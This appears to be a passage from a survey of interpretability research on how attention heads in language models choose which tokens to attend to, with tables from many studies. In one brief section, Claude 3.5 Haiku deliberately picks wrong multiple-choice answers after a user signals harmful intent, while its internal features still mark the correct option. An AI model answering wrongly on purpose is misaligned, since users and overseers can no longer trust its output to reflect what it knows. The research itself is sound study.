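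The comparison with other sources of bad answers is more informative than the overall gain. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, with 128,000-token inputs.

| Source of the rejected answers | Average | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |
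| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |

Summaries improved regardless of which answers the model learned to reject, so retrieval heads do not explain that gain. Re-ranking, which requires the model to compare passages with a question, improved only when the rejected answers came from a model with its retrieval heads masked. The training requests averaged 64 tokens, so the model was not simply practising on long texts. Training also raised copying scores by an average of 0.051 in the 40 heads that Ma and Okazaki had masked, compared with 0.001 in the other heads.

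The evidence from other models is weaker. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, but masking random heads raised it to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works less well when a model spreads retrieval over more heads, because the remaining heads make up for the masked ones. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only four models.

### Predicting the effect of deletion

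Researchers found retrieval heads by searching for one kind of behaviour. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) takes a more general approach. Its method, AT2, learns from deletion experiments which heads to rely on when predicting how a response would change if parts of the text were missing.

AT2 starts with a model's response to an input and divides the input into sources, which can be tokens or sentences. It deletes each source with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it, then records how likely the model is to produce the same response. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 runs of the model.

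For every source s, AT2 also records A_h(s), the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the response. This is the total weight on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head then gets one coefficient θ_h, and the source's score is

τ(s) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s)

AT2 predicts the effect of a deletion by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of the measured probabilities. All coefficients start out equal, which is equivalent to averaging attention over heads, so any differences in how heads are weighted come from the deletion data. After training, AT2 can score a new text without deletions.

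Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores in two ways. The top-k drop measures how much less likely the response becomes without the k highest-scoring sources:

top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k sources)

If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability of a response from 0.5 to 0.05, the top-5 drop is ln 10, or about 2.3. A better method finds sources whose removal causes a larger drop. The linear datamodeling score tests the rest of the ranking by making many random deletions and computing the rank correlation between the actual probabilities and the predicted sums. A method that identifies the most important sentence but orders the others at random could have a good top-1 drop and a poor linear datamodeling score.

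An example from Phi-3.5-mini shows why the choice of head matters. The model was asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. It correctly answered 21 yards, then added in a second sentence that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it wrote the second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, which also gives the lengths of six touchdowns. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 attended strongly to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest. AT2 gave its highest scores to tokens related to the field goals, much as a method that ran 256 new deletions on this one text did.

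The layer-19 pattern could be copying, because the response repeats the three numbers. It is also one example chosen for display. The broader comparison covered summarisation and question answering in Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and a gradient method on both measures. It did about as well as fitting many new deletions for each text, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that a head's usefulness is a fairly stable property of the model.

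This is direct evidence that attention weights contain information about what an output depends on, but that information is usable only after deletion experiments have shown which heads to weight heavily. All three heads in the football example attended strongly to something, and their heat maps don't show which one predicts the effect of removing text. AT2 also ignores value vectors. Its coefficient for a head can compensate if that head usually passes on little, but not if a particular token has an unusually small value vector.

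### Relevant passages that the answer does not need

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted AT2 to language models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. It tested, on 3,279 questions from seven datasets, whether the highest-ranked unit of a document, usually a sentence or a table row, was one that people had marked as evidence. The table gives the percentage of questions for which it was, for two models and for versions of them trained to choose answers this way.

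| Method | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B, trained | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Attention from the last position, summed over heads | 16.6 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 23.5 |
| The same, averaged over the last four positions | 80.9 | 76.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| AT2 | 41.5 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Deleting one unit at a time | 62.9 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
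| Jevidence | 88.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 85.1 |

Plain attention worked very well or was nearly useless, depending on the model and the positions Cheng and colleagues took it from. Jevidence learns a coefficient for each head, as AT2 does, but it trains on single deletions and also uses attention from the positions just before the last one. The added positions made the biggest difference. Across eight models, switching from the last position to the preceding ones raised the average from 63.1% to 83.5%. In Gemma's input format, the last few positions contain formatting markers, not words of the question, so the model apparently collects evidence at tokens that mean nothing to a reader.

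The comparison puts AT2 at a disadvantage because AT2 normally averages attention over a whole response, and here it had only one position to work with. The two groups also had different aims, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to find the text that influenced the output, while Cheng and colleagues wanted the text relevant to the question, whether or not the model used it.

The right combination of heads can point to relevant text whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Cheng and colleagues separated out the questions for which deleting one marked unit lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05. On these, Jevidence was only 1.2 points better than single deletions in the trained Gemma model and 4.6 points better in the untrained one. On the remaining questions, where the document repeated the evidence or the model could answer without the document, Jevidence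 led by 20 to 42 points. It also found marked evidence for 85.1% of the questions that Gemma-4-12B answered wrongly, compared with 89.9% of those the model answered correctly.

### Heads that gather and heads that aggregate

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of heads that focus on the relevant token without affecting the output. To study how words become linked to things in the world, they trained small transformers on transcripts of conversations with children. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. If the scene mentions a child asking for a new book and the child then begins "I love this", the model should predict the spoken token for "book". It can do so only if it has learned that the two tokens belong together.

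Wu, Ma and colleagues identified two types of heads. Gather heads move information from earlier tokens into the scene token, here "book". Aggregate heads move information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. To find them, the researchers computed saliency, which is each attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. They classified a head as a gather or aggregate head if at least 30% of its total saliency followed the corresponding route.

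They then set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word. Higher surprisal means worse predictions. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the results for 12-layer models at three points in training.

| Training steps | No heads zeroed | Gather heads zeroed | Random control | Aggregate heads zeroed | Random control |
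|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.37 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.79 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Zeroing the aggregate heads made predictions clearly worse, and the effect grew during training. Predictions did not suffer when the gather heads were zeroed, and surprisal fell slightly. The number of heads removed does not explain the difference, since by 20,000 steps there were on average about six gather heads and seven aggregate heads. Aggregate heads also mattered in models trained on dialogues about photographs, where zeroing them raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while zeroing random heads raised it to 8.11.

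Saliency is a better guide than the attention weight because it accounts for how sensitive the loss is to that weight. It still failed to separate the heads that mattered from those that didn't. One reason may be that the 30% threshold is relative to each head's own total, so a head can qualify even if its total influence is tiny.

Wu, Ma and colleagues offer another explanation. Their test sentences are so simple that the scene token "book" already contains everything the model needs, so gathering more context into it adds nothing. Gather heads might matter when the scene token's meaning depends on the words before it, as when "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

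## What makes a head attend to a particular token

Retrieval scores measure only where a head attends, and masking a retrieval head shows only that the model depends on it. To find out why a head attends to a particular token, researchers have to break the query-key score into components and then change one of them.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method they call QK attribution. Writing the query and the key in terms of the vectors x_i and x_j at the two positions gives

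s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_k

This expression is bilinear, so if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' scores.

The parts here are features, directions in a model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable properties, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath and colleagues find them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. If the features f_m are active at the query position with strengths α_m, and the features g_n at the key position with strengths β_n, the score becomes

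s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n α_m β_n (f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_n) / √d_k + remaining terms

The remaining terms involve constant biases and the reconstruction error, which is whatever the features miss.

Suppose the query position has features A and B with strengths 2 and 1, and the key position has features C and D with strengths 3 and 1. Suppose also that the head's matrices, with the division included, give the pair A–C a value of 0.5, A–D 0.1, B–C 0 and B–D −0.2. Multiplying each pair's value by its two strengths gives contributions of 3, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, which add up to a score of 3. Almost all of the score comes from the A–C pair. Deleting C from the key lowers the score to 0, which divides the token's weight relative to every other token by e³, or about 20.

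A model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature at position j and a target feature at position i in the next layer:

loading = α_s α_t (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) × a_ij

A head's loading is large only if the head attends to position j and the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature. The scores of the heads with the highest loadings are then examined.

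### From "Aunt" back to "Sally"

One prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The heads that attend to the earlier name are induction heads. If a text has contained A followed by B, and A occurs again, these heads attend from the second A to the earlier B and raise the probability of B.

For this to work, the vector at "Sally" must contain information about the word before it. Earlier heads supply that information by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with "title preceding name" features on the key side. The key-side features are also active on words like "Mr." The vector at "Sally" then has a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", the induction heads score tokens higher for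 being names, and also for being names of aunts or uncles in particular.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in the keys of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They left the values unchanged, so the name "Sally" was still available to copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Deleting the token would also have removed the information it held, so it could not have isolated the effect of the keys on the answer.

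They had to change so many heads because when one head stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers started attending to it instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

A single attention score can also have several independent causes. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the head attends to "Sue" partly because features for "Mary" in the query match features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and partly because aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key match each other. Mixed pairs, which combine a feature from one match with a feature from the other, contribute little. The first match is literal and the second depends on the kind of person named, so the head attends to "Sue" because of both wording and meaning.

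The analysis leaves out position, which Kamath and colleagues expect to matter when a text contains several names with titles. Attention to the previous token, the first step of induction, can depend directly on distance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks attention scores into contributions from pieces of the query and key matrices, and describes a pair of pieces that interact most strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Both pieces have their largest weights in the head that attends most consistently to the previous token, but they also have weights in other heads, so more than one head may produce the behaviour.

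### Attending to the correct answer

In another of Kamath and colleagues' prompts, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. Saying that it attended to option B does not explain much, because that leaves out how the heads singled out that option.

The heads with the highest loadings responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Part of their score came from the query's constant bias, which suggests they favour correct answers whatever the context. Another part came from query features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys for B, or also added it to the keys for A or C, the model's answer changed, as this explanation predicts.

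Attention therefore follows meaning here, but earlier parts of the network determine which year is right, and the head responds to the result. How they do this remains mostly unexplained, because reconstruction errors hide the information that flows from the question to option B.

A "correct answer" feature also cannot fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some questions rule such a mechanism out, and that models appear to use a similar mechanism on those questions and on others. For example, a question rules it out if the options come first, because a model that reads from left to right cannot mark the correct option as it reads the options.

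Other features can override the "correct answer" feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two options. Accuracy was 100%, but it fell to 48.1% when the questions followed a statement that the user intended harm. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, yet the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option. A query feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted with key features for harmful content, which lowered the correct option's attention score. Weakening the query feature in some of the middle-layer heads raised accuracy to 93%.

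Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer, though it should have if that pair were the only cause. Still, the experiment shows that the model's internal vectors can mark an option as correct while its attention goes to another, a difference that a heat map doesn't show.

### Matching sounds and meanings

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining a head across a wide range of texts instead of a few chosen prompts. With it, they found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly copy literally, while some in the middle layers match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

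One head matches rhymes, choosing which line break to attend to by the sound of the word before it. In a poem where "gleam" ends a line, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The matching is loose, but the head then simply copies the token it attends to, raising the probability of another line break.

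Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a related split among heads in four open models. Some heads copy one token at a time, and others copy whole words. To find the word-copying heads, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They inserted a head's output at the position just before the word should repeat, and checked whether this made the second token, "ax", more likely. If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Word-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, while token-copying heads attend to the next token to be copied.

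Disabling the word-copying heads and the token-copying heads impaired different tasks. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the outputs of the word-copying heads with their averages lowered accuracy at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect literal copying. Doing the same to the token-copying heads ruined the copying of random tokens and left the other tasks mostly intact. Without 32 of its token-copying heads, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. Similarly, when asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8B rewrote it in a more compact, equivalent form.

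This is good evidence that some heads pass on meaning, but weaker evidence that meaning guides their attention. In the test that identified the heads, the same random tokens preceded the word both times, so the heads could have found it by matching those tokens. In the translation test, the model saw ten foreign words and then wrote their English equivalents in the same order, so the heads could have found each word by its place in the list. The feature pairs for "gleam" and "dream" are better evidence of what draws the attention, though they come from one example.

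Literal matching also seems to work over longer distances than matching by meaning. In Mistral-7B, Oskin identified heads in layers 15 to 22 that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and which occurrence they attend to helps predict the next word. A rule that picked the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it agreed with these heads only about half the time, so they respond to more than exact repetition. But when a question described a passage without sharing any words with it, models found the passage 95% of the time when it was nearby and 0 to 16% of the time at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Oskin found this drop in every model measured, including one with 70 billion parameters.

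### Heads with more than one job

A head that matches meaning in one prompt may do something else in most other texts. Luger and colleagues give the example of an early head that earlier work had studied because it helps the model track line length. The head attends from each line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into those two parts. When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

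The feature pairs in individual examples suggested that the head follows a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. An attribution explains one score in one text, so a rule inferred from several attributions still needs testing.

Many heads have several unrelated roles, at least in small models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in the smallest GPT-2 model and estimated that at least 90% do.

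The head that selects multiple-choice answers may be different. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues looked at its feature pairs in other material, including a sentiment classification task and a two-person conversation. In each case, key features marked some content as relevant, query features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied what it found. The features differed from task to task. They are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps several of them close to "correct answer".

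If this description is right, this head comes closer than any other in these studies to attending to important content in general. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single broad function, but they examined only a handful of examples, and their description is not yet precise enough to test on new text.

### Attention to what does not fit

Some heads give strong weight to pairs of words that don't belong together in meaning, although people tend to read a strong weight as a sign that they do.

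Kamath and colleagues studied attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two agree, and another does so when they conflict, for example when the prompt says red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. When the researchers added a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and reduced a "yellow" one, attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Strong attention to "banana" can therefore accompany either answer, depending on the head.

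Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends to the odd one out. In ordinary text, it attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, with no obvious pattern. In test sentences, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. To test this, they generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, when one of them was not. The country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance.

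The cause is the geometry of the queries and keys. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted each group's average. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the cosine between countries and their own cities is −0.47, while the cosine between countries and cities elsewhere is about zero (0.01).

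The foreign city therefore gets the most attention without matching the country. Suppose each of the four domestic cities gets a score of −2 and the foreign one gets 0. The foreign city then receives 1 / (1 + 4e⁻²), or 65%, of the weight that goes to the five cities, because the head has lowered the other cities' scores. The attention depends entirely on meaning, since it requires information about which cities are in which country. Yet a reader who took the strongest weight as a sign of relatedness would connect the country with the one city outside it.

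Luger and colleagues think the head does more than this. Many of the texts that activate it fit the pattern poorly, and some are not about places.

One of those texts was about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in the phrase "a real laugh". The vector at "a" contained information about Zambia, and the feature pair that contributed most to the score combined an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. A heat map doesn't show these features, so the attention to "a" looks meaningless there.

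When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10, and for the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The head thus attended more to "a" when the country at the query differed from the one the text was about. But the median is far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must also have raised the score.

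The Zambian feature at "a" came from an earlier head. The only previous word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one whose output contains the same Zambian features that the later head responds to when it attends to "a".

Swapping the country names tests the query side directly. The evidence for the key side is attributions and the earlier head's output, and removing the Zambian features from "a" would be a stronger test. Even so, a count of content and function words would show 87% of this head's attention going to the article "a", though the head responded to the subject of the text.

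### Separating meaning from position

A token's place in the text can also draw attention, and place and meaning often go together. Two recent methods keep them apart.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that differ in one chosen property. For a query q, they take keys k₊ that match it in that property and keys k₋ that do not, and compute

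ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples. Whatever the two groups of keys have in common cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC, which breaks the matrix into its strongest pairs of directions, then identifies the directions in the queries and keys through which the property affects the score.

They applied this to heads in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that attend to the items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Each of five categories needed only one direction. To check that these directions matter, Lee and colleagues exchanged the corresponding part of two keys:

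k_a′ = k_a + P(k_b − k_a),  k_b′ = k_b + P(k_a − k_b)

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the five directions, so swapping this category part between two keys leaves the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping it between a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other, far more than swapping the parts along five random directions did. Both words stayed in the same positions, so position cannot explain the shift. Some attention remained on the original item, which means the head also responds to something outside those five directions.

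A second task shows how attention based on position can look like attention based on meaning. The prompt lists nine objects and their boxes (the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on), and the model must output the box that holds the jam. A head can find box Z because it is paired with the word "jam", or because jam and Z both come second in the list. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of order by shuffling the objects while always asking about the same one, and the effect of the word by replacing that object without changing its position.

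Order and the object's identity both affected the score. Order took up two or three directions in the keys, and identity took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. A head that reliably attends to the correct box may therefore be relying partly on the order of a list. Researchers using this method have to choose which property to test in advance, so they would find this only if they thought to test for order.

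Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used a more direct test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied a late head in Pythia-1B that helps the model close brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )". The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. In this head, Pythia encodes position by rotating 64 of the 256 entries of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opening bracket with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another string. The rotation was therefore identical, and only the content of the key differed.

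Across 6,212 such swaps, the average weight on the matching bracket fell from 0.183 to 0.063, so position alone could not have kept the attention there. A second calculation supports this conclusion. The head's largest weight was on the matching bracket in 17.6% of cases normally, in 15.3% when only the unrotated entries counted, and in 0.04% when only the rotated ones did.

"Content" here means bracket type, not word meaning, and the result concerns one head on artificial strings. The donor key came from a different string, so it also differed in whatever else the model had stored about the surrounding brackets. The swap shows that something other than position draws most of the attention, but not that bracket type alone does.

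### Competition between positions

All these methods explain scores better than they explain weights. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5 and 2, so that the first gets 95% of the weight. If the second token's score rises to 6, the first token's share falls to 27%, even though its own score and the feature pairs that produce it haven't changed. QK attribution can list the pairs for each token, including those that lower a score, but Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for the pairs that determined how the weight was divided. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A the higher score. Examining one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal such a rule.

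Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for competition between tokens in their method, ACC++. For one head and one attended token, ACC++ splits the vectors at the attending and attended positions into the outputs of earlier heads and layers. It breaks each output down along the strongest directions of the head's query-key matrix, then removes the pieces that contribute most, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because it recalculates the softmax after each removal, a piece counts as important if it raises the token's score relative to those of competing tokens.

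This approach needs no sparse autoencoder, but many of the pieces it finds are hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each piece, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the piece was most active better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three. The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass it.

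All of those pieces came from a single task, in which the model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and then has to supply "Mary" as the person John gave something to. Even within this task, the causes of attention varied. In GPT-2, the same heads received different information depending on which name came first. In Pythia, the causes changed with small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the prompts, the models often reused the same heads, but the information directing those heads' attention was frequently specific to the language.

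## Forcing attention onto chosen tokens

If attention determines how much a token influences the output, giving a token more attention should change what the model writes. Kamath and colleagues shifted attention by editing single features in the keys of selected heads. A less precise method is to raise the attention scores of chosen tokens directly while the model runs. Some experiments with this method found almost no effect, and others found large improvements. The results seem to depend on which tokens receive the extra attention, how much they receive and in which heads.

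### Boosting function tokens

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tested the idea that function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, collect context from the words around them and relay it to later tokens. They had some evidence for this in OPT-1.3B. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing the prepositions before a target word with newlines lowered the word's probability more than replacing the same number of content words did. The same was true at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2 and at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

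If the chain works through attention, more attention to function tokens should help. Dangal and Shakya's method, relay-aware attention, adds a constant to the scores of these tokens before the softmax:

a′_ij = softmax_j(s_ij + B_j),  where B_j = δ for function tokens and 0 for all others

They applied it in every head and layer, with δ up to 2. Adding δ multiplies a token's weight relative to the unboosted tokens by m = e^δ, which is 7.4 when δ is 2. The actual increase is smaller because the weights must still sum to 1. If the boosted tokens start with a share p of a head's attention, their new share is

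p′ = mp / (1 + (m − 1)p)

With m at 7.4, a share of 5% grows to 28%, but a share of 80% grows only to 97%.

Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved before interpreting the results. With δ at 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These increases are surprisingly small. In a single head, the formula would produce them only if function tokens already held about 78 to 84% of the weight, which is unlikely in models where the first token receives most of it. The starting values also nearly match the average weight on all tokens at that distance (0.0113 and 0.0110), so the check may have included content tokens and understated the shift.

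The table shows the effect of the boost in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning improvement.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | Not significant (at best +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | Not significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse at every δ (at most −5.03) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not control it, but their experiment is too weak to establish that. Both LLaMA results rest on two seeds. The largest loss in LLaMA-3.2-3B came with δ at 0.1, which multiplies relative weights by only 1.1, so that loss may well be due to chance. They verified the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that the first token could have absorbed the boost at longer distances. All four models are small base models, trained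 to predict text but not to follow instructions. Giving every head the same boost could also help some heads while disrupting others.

It is also unclear what the percentage points measure. Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", and the only definition they give is the percentage by which average attention falls between a distance of 5 tokens and a longer one. If they used that measure here, the experiment shows how the boost changed the attention curve but does not show whether it affected the models' predictions.

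### Inserting commas instead

Changing the text had a clearer effect. Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough stand-in for clause boundaries, and compared this with inserting the same number of random content words at random positions. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the target word's probability fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, at 50 tokens, the commas moved the target word up 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for the random words. Commas between content words also worked better than commas at regular intervals.

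Dangal and Shakya's explanation for the contrast is that an inserted comma adds a position where the model can compute a new vector from the preceding text, while relay-aware attention only makes the model draw more heavily on existing vectors. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that models collect the sentiment of preceding words at commas.

But the vector at a new comma can influence later positions only if they attend to it, so the explanation suggests that attention is necessary, though more of it isn't always better. Relay-aware attention also changes the existing vectors, because it acts in every layer and alters what each function token collects from earlier tokens.

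The benefit of the commas is uncertain. Dangal and Shakya treat the commas' change of −0.007 as damage when they call it 4.1 times smaller than the −0.029 from random words, but elsewhere they treat negative changes as improvements. If negative means damage, the commas made GPT-2's predictions slightly worse, though less so than random words, which disrupt a sentence more. The rankings in LLaMA-3.2-3B did improve, but the probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, so these words were very unlikely with or without the commas.

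### Fading attention and retrieval

Average attention falls steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens of distance and then levels off. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back receives 92% less attention than a token 5 positions back. The drop is 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. To test whether this drop limits retrieval, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text. They checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

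With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. By Dangal and Shakya's own figures, attention fades least in OPT, which retrieved best, and most in GPT-2, which retrieved worst. This contradicts their claim that the gap between OPT and LLaMA is the opposite of what the fading rates would predict, and their conclusion that fading does not predict retrieval. Because the three models also differ in size and design, the results can't show that fading causes poor retrieval, but they aren't evidence against it either.

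Results within each model support the conclusion better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, average attention fell, but success rose from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA. Models can therefore retrieve facts from distances that receive low average attention. One possible reason is that the average covers all heads, while retrieval may depend on only a few. The longer distances also put more filler between the facts, which may have made the facts easier to tell apart.

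### Spreading attention over an image

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports the image experiment mentioned earlier. At every layer of the language model, the method took the attention on image sinks and spread it over the other image tokens, in proportion to the attention they already had. Attention to the relevant object increased by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both models. The result was the same whether the method changed all heads or only those that put more than half of their attention on the image.

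The size of the increase follows from the method. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where the sinks were strongest, they held 66% of the attention within the image. Redistributing all of it to the other image tokens would multiply each token's weight by 1/0.34, or about 2.9. Attention to the object and to the irrelevant background grew by the same factor, so the object gained no advantage, which may be why the extra attention did not improve the answers.

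The same paper did improve accuracy by giving the model new tokens. It used an attention map with the sinks removed to find the most attended region, cut that region out of the original image, and inserted it as a second image when the model became uncertain. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. Like the inserted commas, the second image gave the model new positions to compute with, but it also gave the model new information. All three Qwen3-VL models improved significantly on images so large that the models had at first received only about a third of the pixels, but none improved significantly on images they had already received in full.

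### A message that draws attention and changes nothing

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a mismatch between attention and behaviour without manipulating attention. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks that required a command-line tool they had deliberately broken. Once the model had failed at least five times and its uncertainty had risen, they inserted one of five messages. Some gave technical advice, and others were supportive, telling the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. The table shows how strongly the model's latest 50 tokens attended to each message, and how often the model gave up on the task.

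| Message | Attention | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Supportive, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Supportive, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person, with the words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

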